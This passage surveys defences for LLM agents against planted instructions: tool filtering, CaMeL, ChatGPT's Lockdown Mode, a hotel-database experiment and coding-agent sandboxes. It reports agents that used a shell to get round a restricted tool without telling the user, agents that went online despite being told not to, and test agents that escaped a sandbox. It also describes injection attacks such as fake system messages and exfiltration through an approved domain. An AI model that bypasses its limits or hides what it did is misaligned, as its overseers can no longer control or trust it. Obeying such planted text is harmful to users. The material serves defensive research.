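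### When the email is the task

Suppose Emma asks her agent to deal with whatever the caterer wants in this morning's email. The caterer may want the number of guests, a list of allergies or a deposit. The right action depends on the email's contents, which the agent must not trust under these defences.

A tool filter can't determine in advance which tools the caterer's email will require. It could keep the tools for sending files and making payments in case either is needed, but that gives up most of the protection. AgenTRIM can wait until the agent proposes a payment, but its judge has to decide whether the payment fits Emma's request, and almost anything requested in the email would fit. Under Iyer and Babu's rule, the payment tool stays hidden until someone trusted approves it. CaMeL's planner can't write the steps because it never reads the email. *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement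 Against Prompt Injection* calls this the "data requires action" failure.

CaMeL's planner can handle some emailed requests by writing a branch for each one in advance. For example, the plan might have the agent send the number of guests if the sender asks for it, or pay a deposit to the account on file if the sender asks for one. The email's content determines which branch runs but can't add a new one. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that an attacker can also choose among the branches, so a forged email could trigger a deposit that nobody owes. The method suits routine requests that someone can list beforehand.

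For anything else, there is little an interface could check. Emma has given the email's author some of her authority, so an agent that obeys the email may be doing what she wants or what an attacker wants. A human assistant might phone the caterer. An agent can ask Emma, but she may approve requests out of habit if there are too many, a problem CaMeL's developers acknowledge. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept the limitation and recommend designs that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, in exchange for security.

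### Perfect scores on easy tests

Bhagwatkar and colleagues doubt that AgentDojo and similar benchmarks can be used to distinguish good defences from bad ones. They tested a very simple defence, in which a language model rewrites each tool's output to remove anything suspicious before the agent sees it. With GPT-4o, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, and the agent completed 74.1% of tasks without an attack and 69.2% under attack. The defence was more useful than CaMeL and equally secure, without a special interpreter or any restriction on tools.

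Bhagwatkar and colleagues mostly conclude from this that the attacks are too weak, though it could instead mean that elaborate restrictions are unnecessary. They also found bugs and badly chosen measures in the benchmarks. Agent Security Bench, for example, counts an attack as successful whenever the agent calls a certain tool, even if the tool is harmless.

The two defences also score zero for different reasons. The model that cleans the output has to read the attacker's text, so a new wording might get past it, and its score reflects only the wordings in the test. CaMeL's planner never reads the text, so the attacker's wording can't add a step to its plan. A benchmark with a fixed set of attacks can't show this difference. But CaMeL's guarantee covers only the agent's actions, not the truth of its answers, so the hotel that instructs an agent to recommend it could still get its recommendation.

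A fairer test would let the attacker adapt. Bhagwatkar and colleagues propose a test with three stages. It starts with standard planted text, then tries wording that disguises the text's purpose. If both fail, a language model repeatedly rewrites the attack, using information gathered about the defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's perfect score as proof of immunity, because attackers who adapted in a large test succeeded against every leading model it covered.

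Evidence of this kind about restricted tools is thinner. AgenTRIM's results come from ready-made attacks, but researchers designed the most revealing attacks of 2026 to get past a particular defence. Examples include the forged authorisation and the order that passed from one CaMeL agent to another. Both exploited gaps in the restrictions without needing especially persuasive text, and a more sceptical model might have resisted them. Removing tools and training models to resist therefore work better together than either does alone.

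### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

ChatGPT now has an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that lets people give up tools in exchange for protection against planted instructions. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June, according to the company's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI intends it for people who are more likely to be targets, such as executives and security staff.

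Lockdown Mode removes the same tools every time, whatever the task needs. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, because a request to a live page can carry stolen data in its address. Lockdown Mode also turns off agent mode and deep research, which gathers material from many sources for a long answer. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis or show images from the web, though users can still upload both.

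Willison considers it dangerous for an agent to combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts the outside communication. Willison (2026) likes that the restrictions are deterministic and don't rely on an AI system that an attacker could subvert. He adds that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

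An agent with fewer tools can still read untrusted content. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that, even with the setting on, planted text in an uploaded file or a stored web page can make an answer wrong. Connected apps are another risk, because the mode doesn't switch them all off in organisations with managed accounts. Administrators there decide which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises them to avoid any action whose results an attacker might see. Even an app that can only read data can supply the private data for an attack, and an approved tool may return far more data than the task needs.

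Lockdown Mode also does not affect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex has its own internet access setting, where developers can list the sites it may reach and the kinds of request it may send. OpenAI labels this access "Elevated Risk".

In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that the security firm Check Point had found a way around Lockdown Mode. The attack used a feature for previewing web pages, which is not among the tools that the mode switches off and could open a window outside the restrictions. The attack could have exposed users' private data, but OpenAI has since closed the gap.

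## A hotel database tool with one field removed

When an agent has to keep a tool, planted text can still change the values the model fills in when calling it. CaMeL checks these values, but common software for building agents doesn't. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined LangChain, LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorised. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out a call that redirected the merchant's payouts to an attacker's account.

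A designer can also remove the field that holds the dangerous value. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) tested this on a booking database that many hotels share. The database belongs to the Saudi company Fandaqah, where three of the four researchers work.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The paper's title refers to Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a "nearly true story" about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler, a program that prepares other programs to run, kept usage statistics in its own directory and had permission to write there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills with debugging output.

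Hardy explained that the compiler had both its own permissions and its user's, but no way to specify which to use for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their output file, and a user who wasn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for it.

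*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes the same problem with an AI agent. An employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which may open it, obliges. If R is the set of permitted pairs of user and resource, the problem arises when

(user, database) ∉ R but (agent, database) ∈ R

The usual fix is to have the agent act with the user's permissions instead of its own. Google's developer guide *Safety and Security for AI Agents* recommends this where users have different levels of access, but warns that the permissions a user passes on are often broader than the agent needs.

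The hotel experiment is about that excess. Suppose a manager runs three hotels and asks her agent about today's arrivals at the first. The agent has her permissions and no others. If planted text leads it to request the second hotel's bookings, the server checks whether she may see that hotel, finds that she may, and returns the records. With E as the set of hotels she is entitled to see, one successful attack can expose

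⋃ records(h), taken over every hotel h in E

which is everything at all three hotels, though her question concerned only one.

Baig and colleagues call an agent in this position a stochastic deputy. It has more authority than the current request needs, and it chooses which part to use through a process that nobody can guarantee to be correct. It also receives instructions and data through the same channel. The researchers conclude that a security argument can't depend on the agent choosing correctly.

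### Three versions of one tool

In the experiment, the user was entitled to three hotels and was working on one. The agent had a tool for fetching reservations, in one of three versions:

- **With the field:** `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)`. The model names a hotel and a maximum number of bookings. The server returns them if the user is entitled to that hotel.
- **Without the field:** `get_reservations(limit)`. The server takes the hotel from the session.
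- **With the field and a written rule:** the first version, plus a standing instruction never to fetch another hotel's records and to ignore any text that asks for them.

Besides a few harmless control tasks, the agents received three kinds of request for another hotel's records. In the first, the user asked for the same figures for a second hotel, on the plausible pretext of preparing a comparison. The second was an order disguised as a privileged system message. The third was an order hidden in a guest's note, which the agent would read when it fetched the bookings.

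Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight model configurations from five providers. Three of the configurations were closely related tiers of GPT-5.6. Some agents used the tool through MCP and others through typed commands. Before pooling the results, the researchers checked in 27 test cases that both routes enforced the same limits. They counted a leak whenever the tool server's log showed that an agent had received another hotel's records, regardless of what the agent reported.

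### What the agents fetched

These are the trials with the plausible pretext in which agents obtained the second hotel's records:

| Model | With the field | Without the field | Field and written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 of 18 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 3 | 1 of 13 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 11 of 13 | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | Not tested |
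| GPT-5.6, three tiers | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 26 of 41 | 12 of 56 | 0 of 33 |

With the field present, agents attempted the read in 26 of the 41 trials, and the server returned the records every time. Some agents raised the question of authorisation but fetched the records anyway. One asked the user to confirm that they had clearance but gave the figures in the same answer. Only the GPT-5.6 models declined. Some cells in the table cover only two or three trials, too few to show much about how often those models would attempt the read.

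"Leak" is a harsh word for some of these cases. The user was entitled to see the second hotel's data and had asked for it, so the agent would have been right to provide it to a manager preparing a comparison. Baig and colleagues deliberately chose an ordinary request because its wording doesn't reveal whether it serves the manager or an attacker. The result of 26 out of 26 follows from how the entitlement check works and doesn't measure how often an attack would succeed.

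With the field removed, the server never accepted a call that named another hotel. At least 24 of the 56 agents tried to get the records, including all 13 running Gemini. The count is a minimum because a valid MCP call had no field for a hotel's name, so runs with only valid calls left no attempt to log.

The pattern across models was different for the cruder attacks. With the field present, the fake system message worked in all 18 trials with GPT-5.4-mini and all 18 with Gemini, but in none of the 13 with Claude or the 15 with GPT-5.6. The command in the guest's note worked on Gemini in 9 of 18 trials and never on GPT-5.4-mini.

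These two attacks failed in all 108 trials in which the field was missing or the written rule was in force. But all 108 used Claude or GPT-5.6, which had also ignored the attacks when the field was present and there was no rule. The researchers didn't repeat the attacks on the two models that had most often obeyed them. The tool's design already makes it clear that no model can enter a second hotel, so the trials add little.

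### Records from outside the tool

In 12 of the 56 trials without the field, agents that had a shell bypassed the tool and reached the other hotel's records. Eleven of these agents ran on Gemini and one on GPT-5.4-mini. None mentioned the bypass in its answer to the user.

Baig and colleagues propose binding a session's scope (the hotels it covers) to a credential signed by the company's identity service. An agent can't create or alter this credential without the signing key. The test set-up lacked this protection, but Fandaqah's production server has it and refused every request the researchers sent with a missing, altered or unsigned credential. They did not repeat the agent trials with signed credentials, so no experiment has yet combined the two measures.

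The researchers at first thought the shell explained why some agents bypassed the tool and others didn't. The two small open models had no shell and used only the tool, but they were also the smallest models and came from different developers, so the shell might not have been the reason. The researchers then ran Claude Opus 5 through MCP with and without a shell and file access, keeping everything else the same. With the hotel field removed, there were no leaks in 15 trials with the shell or in 15 without it.

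This shows that a shell alone doesn't make an agent go around its tools. It can't show whether the shell mattered for Gemini, because Claude never went around the tool, so removing the shell had nothing to prevent. Most of the 30 trials were also weak tests. Claude faced the plausible pretext without the field only 13 times in the whole study, so at least 17 of the 30 trials carried some other request, mostly attacks that Claude ignored anyway. Removing Gemini's shell would have been more informative, but the Gemini harness could not be set up for MCP in the same way.

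Even zero in 15 is compatible with a true rate of up to 20%. Baig and colleagues cautiously conclude that an operator should control what an agent can reach outside its tools, because a model's tendency to bypass them may change with the next update.

### A low rate and a missing request

The written rule has the best result in the table, reducing Claude's leaks from 18 in 18 trials to none in 18. GPT-5.6 had no leaks even without the rule, and the other models never received it, so the evidence that it works comes only from Claude.

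Its 33 trials without a failure are a sample, and the true failure rate could be above zero. With the method that the researchers used, the upper end of the 95% interval after n trials without a failure is

z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

For n = 33, this gives about 10%. Getting it below 1% would take about 380 trials without a failure, and below 0.1% would take more than 3,800. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that handles ten thousand such requests a day would still have ten leaks daily.

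Results from more trials would also apply only to the same model, the same rule and similar requests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini obeyed every fake system message while GPT-5.6 obeyed none, so an operator who switched to a cheaper model could end up with one that obeys more of them.

Removing the field gives a different kind of assurance. Let h be the hotel that the model names and s the hotel that the server has recorded for the session. The tool returns

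- with the field: records(h), if h is in E
- without the field: records(s)

Planted text can change h because the model writes h, but it can't change s through this tool, whatever the model writes. Anyone can confirm this by reading the tool signature, and more trials wouldn't make it more certain.

However, the assurance covers only the tool. It extends to the agent if the agent has no other route to the records and can't alter s, and the 12 trials show what happens when that condition fails. The server also has to apply s correctly. In Fandaqah's database, a returning guest's booking at one hotel can point to a customer record that another hotel created. In the worst-affected pair of tables, 15.72% of rows linked one hotel's record to another's. Unless the server also restricts the customer table, a query limited to one hotel's bookings could still return a guest's contact details from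 another hotel's record.

Baig and colleagues restrict every table in a query, but they don't claim to have proved that the whole system is secure. In production, the application's code applies the restriction, so any program that connects to the database without using that code could read every hotel's data. They have tested a stronger version, which the database itself enforces, only on a local copy. They have an obvious interest in a design they built, and outsiders can't check the production data, but they do report results that count against the design, including the 12 trials.

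### Checking the value instead

With the field, the server accepted any of the user's three hotels, while the session without it covered only one. The experiment didn't separate the effect of this difference from the effect of removing the field. A tool that kept the field but rejected every hotel except the current one would have blocked the same requests.

Developers already use checks of this kind. Google gives an example in which the software compares the user ID in a tool call with the one stored for the session and blocks the call if they differ. Mellafe Zuvic built a checker called ScopeGate, which compares the values in each call with limits that the operator sets in advance and the model cannot change. ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get past it. It also blocked all 29 unauthorised attempts by a language model that was told the reason for each refusal.

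An earlier prototype of ScopeGate let through a payment amount that wasn't a valid number. Removing a field avoids this kind of mistake because the model no longer supplies a value that needs checking. But a designer can remove a field only if something other than the model can supply the value. A support agent that issues refunds usually has to work out the amount, so capping the amount is more practical than removing the field.

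Existing products also let the server supply the value. Google's *AuthServices* describes database tools that take a parameter's value from the user's signed identity token. Amazon Web Services' *Enforcing tenant isolation* recommends that an MCP server obtain credentials limited to one customer's data. The remedy is therefore older than the hotel experiment, which adds measurements of what agents do with and without it.

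The remedy protects more when the credential covers fewer hotels. Fandaqah's signed credential lists every hotel the user is entitled to, and the production server restricts queries to that list. An agent working for the manager of three hotels can therefore still receive records from all three. This meets Baig and colleagues' formal goal that no agent should see records its user isn't entitled to, but the tool with the field met that goal too. In the experiment, the protection came from limiting the session to one hotel.

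For tasks that need a choice of hotel, the paper suggests a separate tool that offers only the hotels the user is entitled to. If the agent chooses the hotel, planted text can influence that choice, just as it could influence the original field. The manager could instead pick the hotel from a menu before the agent starts. Invariant Labs, a security company, suggests similarly limiting agents that work on GitHub to one code repository per session. With such a limit on hotels, a manager who wants to compare two of them would have to open a session for each or approve one that covers both.

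## Sandboxes around coding agents

In the hotel experiment, some agents used a shell to bypass the restricted tool. A shell can start any program on the computer, so a developer can't list everything an agent might do with it. A sandbox, a modest form of boxing, instead limits which files and network addresses those programs can reach.

### What Claude Code and Codex restrict

Claude Code and Codex can both run on a programmer's own computer, where an ordinary command can change or delete anything the programmer can. According to Anthropic's current documentation, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. By default, they need approval to connect to any internet address. The same limits apply to any program that a command starts, so the agent can't get around them by writing a script.

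OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar defaults for Codex, which can write only in the working folder and has no network access. Codex's sandbox is on by default, whereas Claude Code users have to turn theirs on.

Claude Code restricts reading much less than writing. By default, sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user lists those files as protected. The user can also have Claude Code give commands a placeholder instead of a password. Software outside the sandbox inserts the real password into requests to approved addresses.

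Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox, explains why it has to limit both files and the network. If the sandbox limits only files, an agent taken over by planted text can read the programmer's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and send them to the attacker. If it limits only the network, the agent can add a line to a file that runs whenever the programmer opens a terminal, and that line will later run outside the sandbox with full network access. Both products also protect some files inside the project folder, including the agent's own settings, because an agent that could edit them might widen its permissions.

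### Enforcement by the operating system

The operating system enforces these limits, so they apply whatever the model decides to run. On Linux, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes connections on. The proxy checks each requested domain against a list of allowed domains and refuses any that aren't on it. Written instructions are not enforced this way, and Liu and Han found that agents they had told to stay offline looked up solutions on the web.

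However, some of Claude Code's actions bypass the sandbox. Its built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can ask to run it again outside. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Administrators can forbid the retry and prevent Claude Code from starting without a sandbox. A user can also put everything behind one boundary by running all of Claude Code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

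Anthropic uses a virtual machine for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, because most of Cowork's users can't judge whether a shell command is safe. The virtual machine also shuts out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but they can't watch the agent's work live in the same way.

### Fewer requests for approval

Before it had a sandbox, Claude Code relied on users to approve its commands. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, reports that users approved about 93% of requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. The sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84%, because commands inside it could run without approval.

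The 84% figure measures convenience, since it counts interruptions rather than harmful actions prevented. Users may read the remaining requests more carefully, but the figure doesn't measure that.

Anthropic also offers an "auto mode", in which a second model reviews commands in place of the user. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. Anthropic therefore recommends it as an extra layer inside a sandbox.

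### Installing a package and running the tests

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to add a package for handling dates to a JavaScript project and then run the project's tests. The agent will use npm, the standard tool for installing JavaScript packages. The tests need a database, which runs on the same computer in Docker, a program that keeps software in separate containers. Each part of this ordinary job needs a permission that also allows other things:

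| What the task needs | What the permission also opens |
|---|---|
| A connection to npm's online store of packages | The agent can download a malicious package, and its requests can carry data out |
| Permission to run the package's code | A stranger's code can do anything the sandbox allows |
| Permission to write in the project folder | The code can alter programs that the programmer later runs outside the sandbox |
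| Permission to write in another folder, if npm needs one | If that folder holds other programs, the code can replace them |
| A connection to the database | On a Mac, the setting opens every service on the computer that accepts local connections; on Linux, the tests have to run outside the sandbox |
| Permission to start the database with Docker | Docker doesn't work in the sandbox, so the command runs with the programmer's full access |

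The permission to start a test database with Docker is the most dangerous. A file in the project folder specifies what Docker starts. Anthropic warns that Claude can edit such a file and then run the Docker command outside the sandbox.

The network permission also allows more than it appears to. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* provides a preset list of about 70 domains for downloading packages, including github.com and google.com. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so an agent that can reach the site may be able to send data to an attacker's account. Claude Code's proxy normally checks only the domain name, because the contents of the connection are encrypted. Codex can block requests that upload data, but an agent can still include some data in the web address it requests.

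### A boundary outside the agent

Marc Brooker, an engineer who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, makes the general case for this kind of limit in *Agent Safety is a Box*. He argues that people use agents because agents find solutions nobody planned for, which also makes it hard to guarantee what they won't do. Training and careful prompts help, but they work by constraining the flexibility that makes agents useful. He therefore wants a deterministic, exact boundary outside the agent, so that people can work out in advance what the agent can do.

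In Brooker's design, the agent runs in a closed environment whose only opening is a gateway that holds the agent's tools and checks every call. If the gateway allows one refund per order and never more than the purchase price, the company knows the most it can lose on each order, whatever text the agent has read.

An exact rule still has to cover everything that matters. The sample rule in Brooker's post checks the username and requires each refund to be below 500, but it doesn't limit the number of refunds, so on its own it would allow a hundred refunds of 499. Anyone who reads the rule can spot this gap, which is an advantage over a model's judgement, but someone has to read it. Brooker's employer sells the gateway he describes, though his argument doesn't depend on that product.

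Anthropic has evidence for putting the boundary outside the agent. In a security exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step was to send the employee's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so Claude had little reason to distrust it. A network limit could have stopped the transfer, but only if the employee couldn't approve the new address, because someone tricked into running the prompt may well approve the address too.

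A limit enforced outside the agent can also fail. Claude Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its list of allowed domains. An outside researcher reported that text planted in a user's file could make Claude upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy enforcing the list let the files through because the address was approved. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain means allowing everything an agent can do there. The proxy now accepts only requests that carry the current session's credential.

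OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An access limit can fail if any service it leaves reachable has a weakness, and more capable agents are more likely to find one.

### Four boundaries besides execution

A sandbox also does not address some kinds of failure. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research on agent safety by five boundaries. A sandbox guards the boundary between the agent and the execution of its actions. The other four separate the agent from its user, its tools, other agents and the outside material it reads.

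Jing and colleagues trace each failure to the first boundary where something gains more trust or power than it should have. In the Cowork case, that happened when Claude treated text in a file as an instruction. The proxy could have stopped only the later upload. Like CaMeL, a sandbox can't keep planted text from putting a false figure in a report.

Planted text can also outlast a session. Agents increasingly keep notes and settings in files that they reload at startup, so an instruction hidden there can return every time. Restarting the sandbox doesn't help if the new session loads the same files. Jing and colleagues found that researchers have studied recovery from this kind of damage less systematically than the attacks. They also note that many benchmarks test one boundary at a time, while real failures often cross several.

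### What a tight enclosure costs

Tighter limits also hinder legitimate work. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much by running 12 models in coding harnesses on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, first with no limits and then without administrator rights. The strictest level also restricted the agents to writing in a few folders and connecting to 205 listed domains.

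All 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more at the strictest level, but by different amounts. Grok 4.5's completion rate fell by 7.1 percentage points and its cost rose by 167%, while Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate fell by 18.3 points and its cost rose by 21%. With only three attempts per task, small differences between agents could be due to chance.

Seven of the tasks were impossible at the strictest level because they required something the rules forbade. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%. The remaining restrictions, including the file and network limits, lowered it by another 1.8 points, though they might have lowered it more if Davidovich and colleagues had added them first.

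The agents rarely gave up when they met a limit. In 200 restricted runs of two tasks, the median cost roughly tripled, almost always because the agent was building a workaround, such as compiling a missing tool from its source code. Nobody had told the agents about the limits, so they learned of them only from error messages. A short description of the rules might avoid some of the added cost, but the study didn't test this.

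Many workarounds were legitimate. For example, when the rules blocked the main archive for the programming language R, an agent could get the same packages from another permitted site, so the block was only a presentation limit. To keep an agent away from particular material, a designer has to block every site that offers it.

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much work was lost because of the limits, but not how much harm the limits would prevent. Their results can't show whether the limits were worth the lost work, because that depends on what the agent could damage without them.

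### Choosing the connections in advance

The same study supports choosing the allowed connections separately for each task. Terminal-Bench has a reference solution for each of its 89 tasks, and 36 of these solutions need to download something. Together, those 36 use 30 domains. The general list of 205 domains included only nine of them, and left open nearly 200 that none of the solutions used. A list for each task could be much shorter and cause fewer failures.

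The reference solutions also predicted where the limits would lower the agents' success rate. Davidovich and colleagues ran each solution at the strictest level before looking at the agents' results. On the 50 tasks where the reference solution still worked, the agents' success rate hardly changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 where it failed but another solution was possible, the rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. Everyday work doesn't come with reference solutions, but a company could run its existing build and test scripts under the proposed limits in the same way.

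Codex's cloud version separates the download from the agent's work. A setup script runs first, with full internet access and any passwords it needs. Codex then removes the passwords and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts. In the JavaScript example, the script would install the date package, and the agent would run the tests offline. This works well when the programmer knows which packages the task needs, but if the agent needs another one partway through, it can't download it. Setup is also risky, because a malicious package could run while both the passwords and the network are available.

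Claude Code's auto mode decides which addresses to open only when a command needs them. The agent lists the addresses, and the reviewing model considers them together with the command. If it approves, they are open only to that command and only while it runs. This suits tasks that nobody can fully plan in advance, but it gives up the exactness that Brooker wants, because one model requests access and another grants it. Administrators can instead fix the list, and Claude Code then refuses any additions.

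OpenAI (2026) combines the two approaches for its own staff. Codex can reach expected addresses freely, is blocked from some others, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. OpenAI logs how often the network limits block a connection or require approval, which helps it adjust the rules. GitHub adds a warning about blocked connections to the changes that its Copilot agent proposes. If the same address keeps appearing in these records, an administrator can allow it for the tasks that need it, after checking what else an agent could do there.
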